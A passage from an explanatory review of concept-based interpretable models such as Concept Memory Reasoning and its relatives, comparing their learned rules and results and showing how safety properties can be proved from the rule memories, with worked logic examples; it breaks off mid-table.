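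All of these tests are small. The digit task has 30,000 training pairs and 5,000 test pairs of tiny images, and CMR's hidden layers are 100 units wide. The face task has more than 200,000 photographs, but an existing image network, ResNet-18, had already reduced each one to a list of features. For the reviews, Debot and colleagues first trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on the same concepts and answers, so CMR started from features that already encoded much of the solution. Running every experiment once takes about 18 hours on consumer graphics cards. The team leaves tests in realistic, safety-critical settings to future work.

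The figures also come from the team that designed the model. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in 2024, and the code is public, so the experiments would be easy to repeat. *Integrating Local and Global Interpretability for Deep Concept-Based Reasoning Models* (Debot and Marra, 2024), by two members of that team, describes a model with both a globally interpretable part and a locally interpretable one. In preliminary tests, the model had accuracy comparable to that of its competitors and was less sensitive to the settings that a developer chooses before training. Such stability would be useful for CMR, whose $\beta$ differs by a factor of 300 between datasets.

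### Do the rules make sense?

The correct rules are known for the digit sums and the coloured digits, and CMR found all of them in every run. For each sum, it learned one rule per pair of digits with that sum, such as "the first digit is 1, the second is 2, and the other 18 concepts are absent" for a sum of 3. For the coloured digits, it learned one rule per digit, with both "red" and "green" irrelevant.

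This shows that the training method works, but the tasks are easy. Two digits have only 100 combinations, so each appears about 300 times in the training data, and the correct memory is a list of them. Colour was also a convenient test of irrelevance because Debot and colleagues assigned it at random. They chose $\beta$, the size of the memory and the size of the embeddings partly by looking at the resulting rules. That is sensible if the aim is a readable memory, but it makes the quality of the rules a less independent result than it seems.

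The other datasets have no correct rules to compare with, so the paper judges the learned ones by inspection. Some of the bird rules are believable descriptions of the species. The rule for the Laysan albatross requires white underparts, a white throat and a black eye, and ignores the colour of the wings. The rule for Brewer's blackbird requires black wings, black upperparts and a black bill. However, the model that uses these rules is only slightly better than guessing at ranking the photographs.

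The rules for the faces are much stranger. With twelve concepts, the memory for "male" holds three rules. One requires all twelve concepts at once, including "bald" and "blond", so no real face should meet it. Another is "not bald and not blond". The third requires, among other things, no five o'clock shadow and no baldness. These rules are close to useless as descriptions of men, probably because $\beta$ is high. At 30, a concept stays relevant only if nearly all the positive examples have the same value for it, and what nearly all the men in the photographs have in common is that they lack rare attributes such as baldness.

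Absurdly, the same rules also prevent the model from answering "male" for anyone the encoder marks as bald, unless it also marks the other eleven concepts as present. Two of the three rules require "not bald", and the third requires all twelve concepts, which no real face could have. The data contain too few bald men for this to lower the test accuracy much, but anyone who reads the rules can find the problem in a minute, which is a good argument for a readable memory.

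The printed memory for the reviews has a different problem. One rule for "negative" requires that the food and ambience are not bad, the service is not good and the review does not mention noise. One rule for "positive" has the same conditions except the one about service. Every review that meets the first rule also meets the second, so only the selector determines its answer. Another rule for "positive" requires bad food and service that is not good. Perhaps a few customers gave such places a good review anyway, or perhaps the selector uses this rule to answer no when the food is fine.

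When Debot and colleagues varied the maximum number of rules for one of the two review answers, accuracy stayed about the same, so accuracy doesn't help to tell good memories from bad ones here.

### Adding rules by hand

Since the rules are readable, an expert can also write some of them. Debot and colleagues tested this on the digit sums by making the memory too small for all the correct rules, so CMR had to fit several pairs of digits into one slot. In one rule for a sum of 3, four concepts were irrelevant (a first digit of 1 or 3, and a second digit of 2 or 0) and all the others had to be absent.

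This rule is true for 1 + 2 and 3 + 0, as it should be, but also for 1 + 0 and 3 + 2. The model can still answer correctly if the selector uses the rule only for the first two pairs. This rule is typical of what the regularisation produces, because the two positive examples that share the slot disagree on all four concepts.

After 300 passes through the data, a program compared the learned rules with the correct ones and added every missing rule except one. Training then continued for another 100 passes. In every run, the selector learned to use the added rules, and the learned rules became the correct ones. For the sum of 3, the added rule was "1 and 2", and the learned rule changed to "3 and 0", which is also correct. Once the added rule covered 1 + 2, the only positive example left for the learned rule was 3 + 0, so the regularisation pulled the rule towards it.

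The program had access to every correct rule and supplied all but one of the missing ones. Few experts could do this, and a doctor or engineer would more likely contribute a few rules that are roughly right. The experiment also depended on further training, because the selector has to learn when to use an added rule.

In a second test, Debot and colleagues gave CMR rules from another learning method. They trained a decision tree on one of the two review answers and six of the concepts, then turned each path to a yes into a rule. They compared four models: the tree alone, CMR with only the tree's rules, CMR with the tree's rules and 15 learned ones, and CMR with only 15 learned rules. The tree was the least accurate. CMR was more accurate with the same rules, and clearly more accurate again when it could learn its own. Adding the tree's rules to the 15 learned ones made no real difference.

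CMR's improvement over the tree when both use the same rules is the most revealing result because, if the concept predictions are also the same, only the selector can account for it. When the tree predicts no, none of its yes paths is true, so every rule in CMR's memory is false and CMR must also predict no. When the tree predicts yes, exactly one rule is true, and the selector can choose either that rule or a false one. The selector can therefore improve on the tree only by changing some of its yes predictions to no, and it does so using information about the review that appears in none of the rules.

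## Which other models choose among rules or formulas?

CMR's rules are the same for every input, and only the selector's choice among them varies. Other concept-based models also use rules or formulas, but in some of them a neural network writes the rule after processing the input. A developer who wants proofs before deployment mainly needs to know whether a model has a finite list of rules before any input arrives. With such a list, the developer can check a property like "never predict apple when blue is present" against the written rules, but without one they have to analyse the neural networks themselves.

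### A new rule for every input

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR). Like CMR's rules, each DCR rule is a conjunction in which a concept is positive, negative or irrelevant, but DCR has no memory. It represents each concept by a truth degree between 0 and 1 and by an embedding, which can carry more information about the image than the truth degree. For each answer, two small networks process the concepts' embeddings. $\phi$ outputs the role of concept $i$ (1 for positive, 0 for negative), and $\psi$ outputs its relevance (1 for relevant, 0 for irrelevant).

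DCR then evaluates the rule on the truth degrees $c_i$ with fuzzy logic, which extends "and", "or" and "not" to values between 0 and 1. In the version that Barbiero and colleagues used, "and" is the minimum, "or" is the maximum and "not" subtracts from 1:

$$\hat{y} = \min_i \max(1-\psi_i,\ \ell_i), \qquad \ell_i = \min\big(\max(1-\phi_i,\ c_i),\ \max(\phi_i,\ 1-c_i)\big).$$

The value $\ell_i$ is $c_i$ if the concept is positive and $1-c_i$ if it is negative. If the concept is irrelevant, the outer maximum is 1, so the concept cannot lower the result. Suppose the networks produce the rule *red* ∧ ¬*square* for a photograph with truth degrees of 0.9 for "red", 0.2 for "square" and 0.1 for "table". The three values are 0.9, 0.8 and 1, and DCR scores "apple" at their minimum, 0.8. CMR multiplies the values and gets 0.72. The difference is larger for long rules. With soft concepts, CMR rejects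 a bird that meets each of 112 conditions to degree 0.99, whereas DCR gives it a score of 0.99.

Each DCR prediction therefore comes with a rule that a person can read. The rule also helps to show what would have changed the prediction. Barbiero and colleagues flip the concepts one at a time, starting with the most relevant, until the prediction changes. Because its two networks do not depend on the number of concepts, DCR can run on a different set of concepts from the one it was trained on, whereas CMR's fixed rules do not allow this.

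However, the rule for one photograph is a poor guide to the rule for the next. DCR might produce *red* ∧ ¬*blue* for one apple and *red* ∧ *round* for another, and the second rule is true of an object that is red, round and partly blue. Two photographs can even have the same truth degrees and get different rules, because their embeddings differ. Rounding the roles does give a finite list of at most $3^n$ rules for $n$ concepts, but the list would contain practically every conjunction and so rule out almost nothing.

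Barbiero and colleagues offer a global view of DCR by collecting the rules it generates for the training data, rounding them to ordinary logic and joining them with "or". The resulting formula is a useful summary, but a proof about it is not a proof about DCR, because a new photograph can produce a rule that is not in the formula. The formula is also true whenever any collected rule is true, while DCR applies only the rule it generates for the current input. If the collected rules are *red* ∧ *round* and *table*, the formula classifies a bare table as an apple even when DCR does not.

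The same problem arises with linear equations instead of logical rules. LICEM generates a new linear equation for each input, and De Santis and colleagues examined the weights it gave to "brown underparts" when recognising the crested auklet, a seabird. The weights were spread continuously around zero, so the concept apparently counted for the species in some photographs and against it in others. A model that chose between two fixed equations had only two weights for the same concept, and a person could look up both.

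Writing a new equation for each input also lets disturbances in the input affect the answer through the equation, as well as through the predicted concepts. De Santis and colleagues replaced half of each input with random noise on tasks with numerical answers. LICEM's average error rose to about 100, and it recovered poorly even after they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, probably because correcting the concepts cannot repair an equation affected by the noise.

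### Rules for concepts as well as answers

CMR has a finite list of rules, but they cover only the last step. If the model predicts "black throat" for a bird, no rule explains why. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* describes an extension, Hierarchical CMR (H-CMR), in which concepts have rule memories of their own. One rule that it learned from the bird photographs is

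$$\textit{black throat} \leftarrow \neg\,\textit{yellow throat},$$

where the arrow means "if". Each concept also has its own rule selector. The concepts that appear in the rules for "black throat" are its parents.

Such rules could easily go round in circles. If "red" depended on "round" and "round" depended on "red", the model would have nowhere to start. H-CMR prevents this by learning a number $O_i$, called a priority, for each concept. Concept $j$ can have a positive or negative role in the rules for concept $i$ only if $O_j > O_i$:

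$$p(r_{ij} = P) = \mathbb{1}[O_j > O_i]\; p(r'_{ij} = P),$$

and likewise for the negative role. Here $r'_{ij}$ is the role that the memory would assign without the restriction. If $O_j \le O_i$, concept $j$ is irrelevant with probability 1. Each step from a concept to one of its parents leads to a higher number, so no chain of rules can return to where it began. The paper proves that this scheme can still represent every possible arrangement of concepts without cycles.

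A concept whose rules are all empty has no parents. H-CMR treats it as a source concept, which the neural encoder predicts directly from the image, as in CMR. The concept with the highest number cannot have a parent, so the encoder always predicts at least one concept directly. After the encoder has predicted the sources, the model thresholds each value at 50% and predicts the remaining concepts in order.

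Each selector receives the parents' values and information from the image. Unlike in CMR, correcting a concept by hand can therefore change which rule a selector picks, and the effect can spread to further concepts.

The H-CMR paper reports experiments on four datasets: birds, digit sums, small photographs of everyday objects and a synthetic task with strongly related concepts. H-CMR predicted concepts about as accurately as an ordinary network and two models designed for human corrections. When the team corrected some concepts, H-CMR's accuracy improved far more than the ordinary network's, and about as much as or more than the other two models'. The corrections followed the order of the graph that H-CMR had learned, which may have favored H-CMR, although the supplement also tests other orders. On the digit sums, H-CMR's final answers remained highly accurate when the concept set was small.

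H-CMR can also use rules that people supply. On a version of the digit task, the team gave it rules that defined 18 concepts in terms of 10 others. Accuracy stayed high even when the training data included few concept labels. Through the rules, a label for one of the 18 concepts could help train the other 10.

H-CMR's main addition for verification is that a developer could prove constraints between concepts, such as the paper's example that whenever the model predicts "black wings", it does not predict "white wings" or "pigeon". The paper proposes writing the rules and the possible selections as one logical formula, as in CMR, and giving it to a standard verification tool. If every rule for "black throat" requires "yellow throat" to be absent, the model can never predict both, whichever rule the selector picks. In CMR, the encoder predicts the two concepts separately, so the rules cannot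 prove this. The same is true in H-CMR if both concepts are sources.

The paper describes this check but reports no test of it, so we don't know how many useful constraints a trained H-CMR would satisfy or how long a tool would take to check them. The bird model has 112 concepts with five rules each, so a developer would have up to 560 rules to examine, not counting those for the species. Each concept that has rules also has a neural selector. As in CMR, the rules are not definitions. The rule above is true of a white throat, because a white throat is not yellow, so the selector has to pick a rule that is false to avoid predicting "black throat".

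### Weighted sums and equations instead of logic

De Santis and colleagues keep CMR's selector but allow other kinds of formula. In their Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts, an "expert" is one fixed expression that computes the answer from the concepts. The linear version has up to five sets of weights. The symbolic version has equations built from operators the user chooses, such as +, × and sin.

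Training the symbolic version takes three stages. First, small neural networks take the place of the equations while the encoder and selector learn, and the selector divides the training data among these networks. A search program then tries many equations on each part of the data and keeps those that are short and accurate. Finally, the equations replace the networks, and further training adjusts the numbers in the equations.

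In one of their tasks, each image contains two digits with an arithmetic sign between them, but the concepts include only the digits. No single formula can always give the right answer, because 6 and 2 could give 8, 4, 12 or 3 depending on the sign. The symbolic model learned four equations. Three were exactly the product, the quotient and the sum, and the fourth was the first digit minus 0.83 times the second, which is close to the true difference. The selector has to recognise the sign in the image and choose the matching equation.

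Users can also change the operators later without retraining the encoder or selector. When the task was to predict a position from images of a swinging pendulum, the average error was 3.80 with only addition and subtraction and 0.46 with a full set of operators. A mixture of small neural networks also had an error of 0.46.

De Santis and colleagues compared their models with CMR on several classification tasks. The table shows accuracy in per cent with one expert and with two to five experts. For CMR, an expert is a rule.

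| Dataset | Concepts | CMR, one | CMR, two to five | Linear, one | Linear, two to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 animals | 85 | 95.3 | 96.3–96.6 | 97.6 | 97.5–97.6 |
| 50 animals, few concepts | 9 | 74.1 | 96.5–96.6 | 74.2 | 97.3 |
| 200 bird species | 112 | 0.5 | 0.4–0.6 | 68.6 | 70.0–70.5 |
| 200 bird species, few concepts | 7 groups | 53.5 | 60.6–61.0 | 54.6 | 68.4–69.1 |
| 10 everyday objects | over 100 | 10.3 | 8.9–13.6 | 81.5 | 85.5–85.7 |

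They conclude that algebraic formulas outperform Boolean logic by up to 65% when there are many concepts. Their detailed results contain no gap of exactly that size, and the figure is slightly too low. With equal numbers of experts, the linear model leads CMR by 68 to 70 percentage points on the birds and by 71 to 77 on the everyday objects.

These gaps are large because CMR did no better than guessing, which would give 0.5% for 200 species and about 10% for 10 objects. De Santis and colleagues blame the brittleness of long conjunctions. When they trained the models on random subsets of the concepts, CMR and DCR became less accurate as the subsets grew, while the linear models became more accurate. A CMR rule could treat the extra concepts as irrelevant, but the regularisation in its training favours rules that include them.

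The number of concepts cannot fully explain the gap, though, because CMR was only one or two points behind on the animal dataset, which has 85 concepts. The training may also have put CMR at a disadvantage. De Santis and colleagues trained every task predictor on the true concept labels, whereas Debot and colleagues had trained their bird rules on the encoder's predictions.

The reported sizes of the CMR memories are also puzzling. With one rule per species, the rules for all 200 birds contain about 358 concepts in total, and those for the 50 animals contain about 78, which is fewer than two per species. Such short rules don't fit the explanation that long rules fail, and it is hard to see how they could identify 95% of the animals when the selector has only one rule to choose from. The results are good evidence that CMR can fail badly on large sets of concepts, but they don't show why.

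The results for animals with nine concepts are perhaps more informative. With one expert, both models and a small neural network in the same position scored about 74%. With two experts, all three scored about 97%. Giving the selector a choice added more than 20 points, while it made little difference whether the expert was a rule, a weighted sum or a network.

### Checking equations before deployment

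The expressions form a finite list, and De Santis and colleagues say that being able to examine them all before deployment is an advantage over models such as DCR. They do not report a formal check of any property. Such a check is possible, but it requires more than propositional logic.

Suppose that a linear model chooses between "apple", "tomato" and "plum". Under expert $m$, answer $k$ has the score $s_k^{(m)}(c) = w_k^{(m)} \cdot c + b_k^{(m)}$, where $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant, and the answer with the highest score wins. To check the blue requirement, a program looks for concept values that satisfy

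$$c_{\text{blue}} = 1, \qquad s_{\text{apple}}^{(m)}(c) > s_k^{(m)}(c) \ \text{ for every other answer } k.$$

If no expert's inequalities have a solution, the requirement holds whichever expert the selector picks. The inequalities are linear and their variables are 0 or 1, so integer programming tools and solvers for linear arithmetic can handle them. The search can be slow in the worst case, as it can be for propositional logic.

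Checking each expert separately is enough because the model draws a single expert for each input when it is in use. If it averaged the experts' probabilities instead, separate checks could miss a violation. For example, "apple" could come second to "tomato" under one expert and second to "plum" under another, but still have the highest average.

The symbolic classifiers use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If the concepts are 0 or 1, multiplying two of them is the same as "and", so a tool can convert the products into linear constraints with extra variables. Equations with functions such as sin and exp, which appear in the tasks with numerical answers, need nonlinear solvers, and no method can decide every question about them. But a short nonlinear equation can be easy to check. For the pendulum, the model learned approximately $8\sin(\theta) + 10$, where $\theta$ is the angle.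 A sine is always between −1 and 1, so the predicted position is between about 2 and 18, even if the encoder gets the angle wrong.

A finite list of formulas can still be hard for a person to read. The linear model with two experts has about 27,000 weights for the 200 bird species. A solver can work through them, but a person would learn little from reading them. CMR's lists of rules are much more useful to a human reader, at least when the rules are short.

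### One set of formulas for every input

Some models have a fixed list of rules and no selector. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) puts a layer of logic gates between the concepts and a linear layer. Each gate combines two concepts with an operation such as "and", "implies" or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of the two is true. The model learns which of 16 operations each gate uses, and the linear layer computes a weighted sum of the gates' outputs. The same gates and weights apply to every image.

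The gates have to work with values between 0 and 1 so that the model can learn by gradients. For example, "exclusive or" can be written as $a + b - 2ab$, which gives the usual results when $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1. During training, each gate has a probability for each of the 16 operations. It multiplies each operation's result by its probability and outputs the largest product. Choosing the pairs of concepts at random worked as well as learning them, and Vemuri and colleagues used random pairs because they take less computation.

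LogicCBM reached 81.1% on the 200 bird species, compared with 75.2% for a bottleneck model with a linear last step and 72.6% for one with a multilayer network. On the 50 animals, it scored 90.0%, against 88.8% for the linear model. These numbers are not directly comparable with those of De Santis and colleagues, whose set-up differs, but they show that a model with a logic layer can handle the 112 bird concepts. LogicCBM adds up evidence from many small formulas, so one mistaken concept changes a few terms instead of making the whole rule false.

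In a simpler test, the correct answer was the "exclusive or" of two concepts. LogicCBM learned it as a single gate with 16 parameters and made no errors. DCR used 180 parameters and had an error rate of 0.4%. Its collected rules were equivalent to "exclusive or", in the form "the first but not the second, or the second but not the first".

A LogicCBM is easier to reason about in one respect because it has no selector. Its list describes how the model reaches every answer, whereas a list of CMR rules does not show which rule the model will use. Vemuri and colleagues call the LogicCBM's weighted sum of gate outputs a "logic formula", but it is not one, because other gates can outweigh a true gate. Checking the blue requirement therefore again takes linear arithmetic. A gate's name can also be misleading. If a gate gives "exclusive or" a probability of 0.7 and "and" a probability of 0.3, it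 outputs 0.3 when both concepts are present, although a real "exclusive or" would output 0. A careful check has to use the gate's actual outputs, which is easy with hard concepts because each gate has only four possible inputs.

According to Vemuri and colleagues, Logic Explained Networks take interpretable features as input, and their formulas come from a truth table of the trained network's behaviour on thresholded concepts. The formula thus describes the network, which still makes the predictions. A proof about the formula applies to the network only if the two agree on every relevant combination of concepts. A program can check every combination for a dozen concepts, but not for 112. When Vemuri and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the true bird concepts, the Logic Explained Network reached 51% accuracy and the LogicCBM 64%. They note that the older method, the Logic Explained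 Network, was not designed mainly for prediction.

### Predicting a model and proving something about it

Most of these designs fit a general scheme that Barbiero calls "neural generation and interpretable execution" in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*. Neural networks produce the concepts $C$ and the parameters $W$ of a simple model, such as the roles in a rule or the weights in a sum. The simple model then computes the answer:

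$$p(Y \mid X) = \int_W \sum_C p(Y \mid C; W)\; p(C, W \mid X).$$

In DCR, $W$ is a rule written for the current input. In CMR, it is one of the stored rules, and in LogicCBM it is the same for every input. The scheme therefore includes models with and without a finite list of rules, so knowing that a model fits the scheme does not tell a developer whether its rules can be checked in advance.

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* promises "scalable verification" of interpretability, though not formal proof. Barbiero proposes that a system is interpretable to a person who can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs. The formal version, inference equivariance, requires that the person reach the same conclusion whether they run the machine and translate the result into familiar terms, or translate the situation first and reason about it without the machine.

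The illustration is a thermostat whose manual is missing. Its owner turns a wheel to position 6, the display changes to 1 and the room becomes too hot. He works out that higher positions mean more heat. He can now predict from the wheel whether he will be comfortable, and his prediction agrees with the display. He doesn't know how the electronics work, but for this test he understands the thermostat.

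Checking this agreement completely would mean comparing the person's forecast with the machine's output in every possible state, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. To make verification scalable, Barbiero suggests examining each step of a model separately and splitting complicated steps into simple pieces, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The argument is theoretical, with no experiment on whether people can forecast such models, and it does not cover the concept encoder, which needs a separate check.

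A model can pass this test and still violate a safety requirement. For example, a model that labels every round object an apple is very easy to predict, but it breaks the rule that apples must be red. Conversely, a solver might prove that a linear model with 27,000 weights never answers "apple" for a blue object, even though nobody could predict its other answers by reading the weights.

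## Which properties can be proved from the rules alone?

After training, a CMR memory is a fixed list of rules, but a neural network, the selector, still picks among them for each input. Debot and colleagues treat this choice as unknown, so a property counts as proved only if it holds for every rule the selector could pick. Such a proof does not depend on the selector's weights, so a developer can retrain the selector without repeating the proof, provided the rules stay the same.

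### The global formula

To use ordinary logic tools, a developer first has to write the whole memory as one propositional formula. This takes three steps. The roles are known after training, so each rule reduces to a plain conjunction such as *red* ∧ ¬*square*, written $R_j$ for rule $j$. Each rule also gets a new variable $s_j$, which is true if the selector has picked that rule. Finally, a constraint makes exactly one of these variables true. The result is the global formula:

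$$\text{ExactlyOne}(s_1, \dots, s_{n_R}) \;\land\; \Big( y \Leftrightarrow \bigvee_{j=1}^{n_R} (s_j \land R_j) \Big).$$

If $s_2$ is the true one, every other term in the big "or" is false, so the formula reduces to $y \Leftrightarrow R_2$. A property of the concepts and the answer is proved if the global formula entails it.

Debot and colleagues illustrate this with two concepts and two rules, $c_1$ and $c_1 \land \neg c_2$. Their formula is equivalent to

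$$(s_1 \oplus s_2) \land \Big( y \Leftrightarrow c_1 \land \big( s_1 \lor (\neg c_2 \land s_2) \big) \Big).$$

The symbol ⊕ is "exclusive or". With two variables it means "exactly one", but a developer who extends the pattern to three rules by writing $s_1 \oplus s_2 \oplus s_3$ gets something else. A chain of exclusive ors is true whenever an odd number of its variables are true, so it also allows all three rules to be selected at once. The correct constraint for three rules is

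$$(s_1 \lor s_2 \lor s_3) \land \neg(s_1 \land s_2) \land \neg(s_1 \land s_3) \land \neg(s_2 \land s_3).$$

The constraint requires at least one rule to be selected and forbids selecting any two together. A memory of 20 rules has 190 such pairs, which a computer can easily handle.

The chained formula entails the same properties as the correct one when those properties mention only the concepts and the answer. If it lets several rules be selected, $y$ is yes when at least one of them is true and no when all of them are false, so one of those rules could have produced the same answer by itself. The mistake matters for properties that mention the selection, such as "if rule 1 is selected and false, the answer is no". The correct formula entails this property, but the chained one does not, because rule 2 could also be selected and be true.

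Leaving out the "at least one" part would be worse, because the formula makes the answer no when no rule is selected. A developer could then never prove that any possible combination of concepts leads to yes. Debot and colleagues describe the third step as adding "mutual exclusivity constraints", which, taken literally, forbid selecting two rules but allow selecting none. Their two-rule example is correct because ⊕ requires exactly one of the two rules to be selected.

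### The two-rule example, worked through

Let $c_1$ be "red", $c_2$ be "square" and $y$ be "apple". The first rule is then *red* and the second is *red* ∧ ¬*square*. Two concepts have four combinations:

| red | square | Rule 1: *red* | Rule 2: *red* ∧ ¬*square* | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | no | yes or no |
| true | false | yes | yes | yes |
| false | true | no | no | no |
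| false | false | no | no | no |

In the last two rows, both rules give no, so the formula entails ¬*red* → ¬*apple*. In the second row, both give yes, so it entails *red* ∧ ¬*square* → *apple*.

The property *red* ∧ *square* → ¬*apple* cannot be proved, although the second rule excludes squares, because the first rule ignores "square". A counterexample is the assignment in which "red", "square", $s_1$ and "apple" are true and $s_2$ is false, which satisfies the global formula but violates the property. The opposite property, *red* ∧ *square* → *apple*, cannot be proved either, because the selector might pick the second rule.

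### Two tests that replace the table

A table with a row for every combination soon becomes too long, but most checks don't need one. Let φ be a condition on the concepts, such as *blue* or *red* ∧ *square*.

**"φ implies no" holds exactly when φ contradicts every rule.** If some rule $R_j$ does not contradict φ, then some combination of concept values makes both φ and $R_j$ true. If the selector picks rule $j$ for that combination, the answer is yes, which is a counterexample. If φ contradicts every rule, then all the rules are false whenever φ is true, so the answer is no whichever rule the selector picks.

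**"φ implies yes" holds exactly when φ entails every rule.** If every rule is true whenever φ is, the answer is yes whichever rule the selector picks. If φ is true for some combination of concept values on which $R_j$ is false, the selector could pick rule $j$, and the answer would be no.

These two tests cover every property that mentions only concepts and one answer. For each combination of concept values, a property allows both answers, only yes, only no, or neither. If it allows both, there is nothing to prove for that combination. If it allows only one, every rule must give that answer. If it allows neither, the property can't be proved, because the model always gives some answer. So no CMR memory entails a statement about the concepts alone, such as "bald and blond never occur together".

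A combination on which all the rules agree has a forced answer, and forced answers are all that a developer can prove. They fit into one line:

$$\big( R_1 \land \dots \land R_{n_R} \rightarrow y \big) \;\land\; \big( y \rightarrow R_1 \lor \dots \lor R_{n_R} \big).$$

The answer must be yes if all the rules are true, and it can be yes only if at least one is. Every provable property of the concepts and the answer follows from these two implications. The memory from earlier has the rules *red* ∧ ¬*square* and *table*, so its three concepts can combine in eight ways. The answer must be yes for one combination (a red object that is not square, with a table) and no for three. For the other four, it can be either.

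If a memory contains two different rules, they give different answers for at least one combination, so that combination has no forced answer. A memory that forces an answer for every combination therefore holds only one rule, possibly stored several times. A memory can also force no answers at all.

The concepts' roles show which properties might be provable. "Never predict apple when blue is present" requires "blue" to be negative in every rule for "apple". If "blue" is irrelevant in even one slot, the property fails, even if the selector never uses that slot. Guarantees that the model will predict "apple" are even rarer, because all the rules for "apple" have to be true together, which is impossible if any concept is positive in one rule and negative in another.

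A developer who wants the blue requirement can also impose it during training. Debot and colleagues suggest restricting which roles a concept may take. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* describes how to do this in H-CMR, the extension with rules for concepts, by fixing the probability of the desired role at 1 and the other two at 0. If "blue" is negative in every slot from the start, no later check is needed. However, the model can then never recognise an apple with a blue sticker if the encoder marks it as blue.

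### What the check costs

If φ is a conjunction, the developer can run both tests by comparing φ with each rule, concept by concept. φ contradicts a rule when some concept is positive in one and negative in the other. φ entails a rule when everything the rule requires also appears in φ. For a bird species with three rules over 112 concepts, this takes at most 336 comparisons. If φ consists of alternatives joined by "or", the developer can test each alternative separately.

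More complicated conditions may need a SAT solver, a program that searches for an assignment that makes a propositional formula true. The developer gives it the global formula and the negation of the property. If no assignment satisfies both, the property is proved. Otherwise, the solver returns an assignment that does, and the developer can see which concept values and which rule cause the violation, and fix that rule.

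In the worst case this search is slow. Deciding whether one propositional formula entails another is co-NP-complete, so a counterexample is quick to confirm, but no known method finds one or rules one out quickly in every case. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies rules that an algorithm has extracted from an existing network. In most of the cases studied, it is also co-NP-complete to check whether the rules apply to the network, whether they are consistent, or whether they determine the output for every input. CMR avoids the first check because its rules are the last step of the model rather than a description of another network.

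The worst case is unlikely to matter for memories like those in the CMR paper. Each rule fixes the value of every concept it mentions, so the solver only has to check what remains of φ after those values are substituted. If φ consists of single concepts and restrictions of the form "not both *a* and *b*", known algorithms can check each rule in time proportional to the length of the formula.

Debot and colleagues used a "naive model checker" that tried every assignment of the concepts allowed by the formula and tested the property on each. It involved neither list comparison nor a solver. With 12 concepts and three rules, there are 4,096 × 3 = 12,288 cases, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. The 20 digit concepts have about a million combinations, which is still easy. The 37 face concepts of their largest model have about 137 billion, and the bird concepts have far too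 many to check this way. They note that established verification tools could handle these larger cases, but they did not test any.

### The digit sums

The first of their two published checks concerns the task of adding two handwritten digits. Its aim was to confirm that CMR "never uses more than one positive concept" per image, so that no rule requires the first digit to be both a 3 and a 5. For every sum $y$, image $k$ and pair of different digits $i$ and $j$, the property is

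$$y \land c_{k,j} \rightarrow \neg c_{k,i}.$$

This property means that two digits in the same image rule out every possible sum. Each of the two images has 45 pairs of digits, and there are 19 possible sums, so the check covers 90 × 19 = 1,710 statements. Every learned rule requires one digit to be present in each image and the other 18 concepts to be absent. Any two digits in the same image therefore contradict every rule, so all the statements hold.

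The formula requires more than the description in words. To contradict every pair of digits, a rule must make at least nine of the ten digits in each image negative. A rule that required a first digit of 1 and ignored the other nine would have only one positive concept for that image, but it would fail the check because it would still be true if 3 were also on. The merged rule that CMR learned for a sum of 3 when its memory was too small also fails, because it ignores 1 and 3 in the first image, so both can be on.

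The property adds little as a safeguard because the encoder can never predict two digits for one image. Two digits could be on at once if a person corrected a 5 to a 3 by hand and forgot to switch the 5 off, and the model would then answer no for every sum.

The same rules also entail that the model can never give a sum that conflicts with the digits it has predicted, a much more useful property that the paper does not mention. Every rule for "the sum is 6" requires two digits that add up to 6. If the encoder predicts a 2 and a 3, all these rules are false, and the answer for 6 is a forced no. For a sum of 3, the memory forces a no on all but four of the 1,048,576 combinations. Those four are the correct pairs, and the model might still miss the sum for them, because only one of the four rules is true and the selector has to find it. Only the sums 0 and 18 also have a forced yes, because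 a single pair of digits produces each of them.

A developer can also check whether the model could ever predict two answers together, by joining their global formulas with "and". It cannot if every rule for one answer contradicts every rule for the other. CMR's design would allow it to predict both "the sum is 3" and "the sum is 4", but the learned rules prevent this because no pair of digits has both sums.

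H-CMR needs this test more often, because its concepts have rules as well. If neither "black wings" nor "white wings" appears in the other's rules, a developer can try to prove that the two never occur together by comparing each rule for one with each rule for the other. With five rules each, that takes 25 comparisons. If some pair doesn't clash directly, the property may still hold, because the concepts in those two rules may exclude each other through their own rules. Checking this requires running a solver on the rules for all the concepts together.

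In the version of the digit task without concepts for 0 and 1, one obviously true property cannot be proved from the rules. If one image shows an 8, the sum cannot be 0. Yet the learned memory for "the sum is 0" includes a rule that requires an 8 and none of the other digits that still have concepts. Debot and colleagues explain that CMR learned some arbitrary rules for this answer to make negative predictions. When neither image shows an 8, the selector can pick this rule, which is then false, and the model correctly answers no. But the rule is true for an 8 and a 0, so the memory does not entail the property.

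### Bald people with wavy hair

The second published check concerns the celebrity faces. Debot and colleagues state that their memory with 12 concepts satisfies *bald* → ¬*wavy hair*. They print the three rules for "wavy hair", which require the following:

1. All twelve concepts are present: five o'clock shadow, arched eyebrows, bags under the eyes, bald, bangs, big lips, big nose, blond hair, blurry, brown hair, bushy eyebrows and chubby.
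2. Six concepts are absent: five o'clock shadow, bags under the eyes, bald, big nose, bushy eyebrows and chubby.
3. Five concepts are absent: arched eyebrows, bald, blond hair, blurry and chubby.

By the first test, the memory entails the property only if "bald" contradicts all three rules. It contradicts the second and third, but the first requires it, so the memory does not entail the property. Of the 2,048 combinations in which "bald" is true, the one with all twelve concepts present is a counterexample if the selector picks the first rule.

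Debot and colleagues set this rule aside because it "trivially" evaluates to false, since nobody can be both bald and blond. This is a domain constraint, a reasonable assumption about which concepts can occur together that must be added to the rules. With a constraint $D$, "φ implies no" holds if φ ∧ $D$ contradicts every rule, and "φ implies yes" holds if φ ∧ $D$ entails every rule. Here, $D$ is ¬(*bald* ∧ *blond*), which contradicts the first rule, and the property follows.

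The table gives the result for this property and two others. The counts come from the printed rules, and Debot and colleagues report verifying only the first property. The printed rule for "male" that corresponds to the first rule above seems to run two concepts together, and the count assumes that it also requires all twelve concepts.

| Property | Combinations that meet the condition | Counterexamples from the rules alone | Counterexamples if nobody is both bald and blond |
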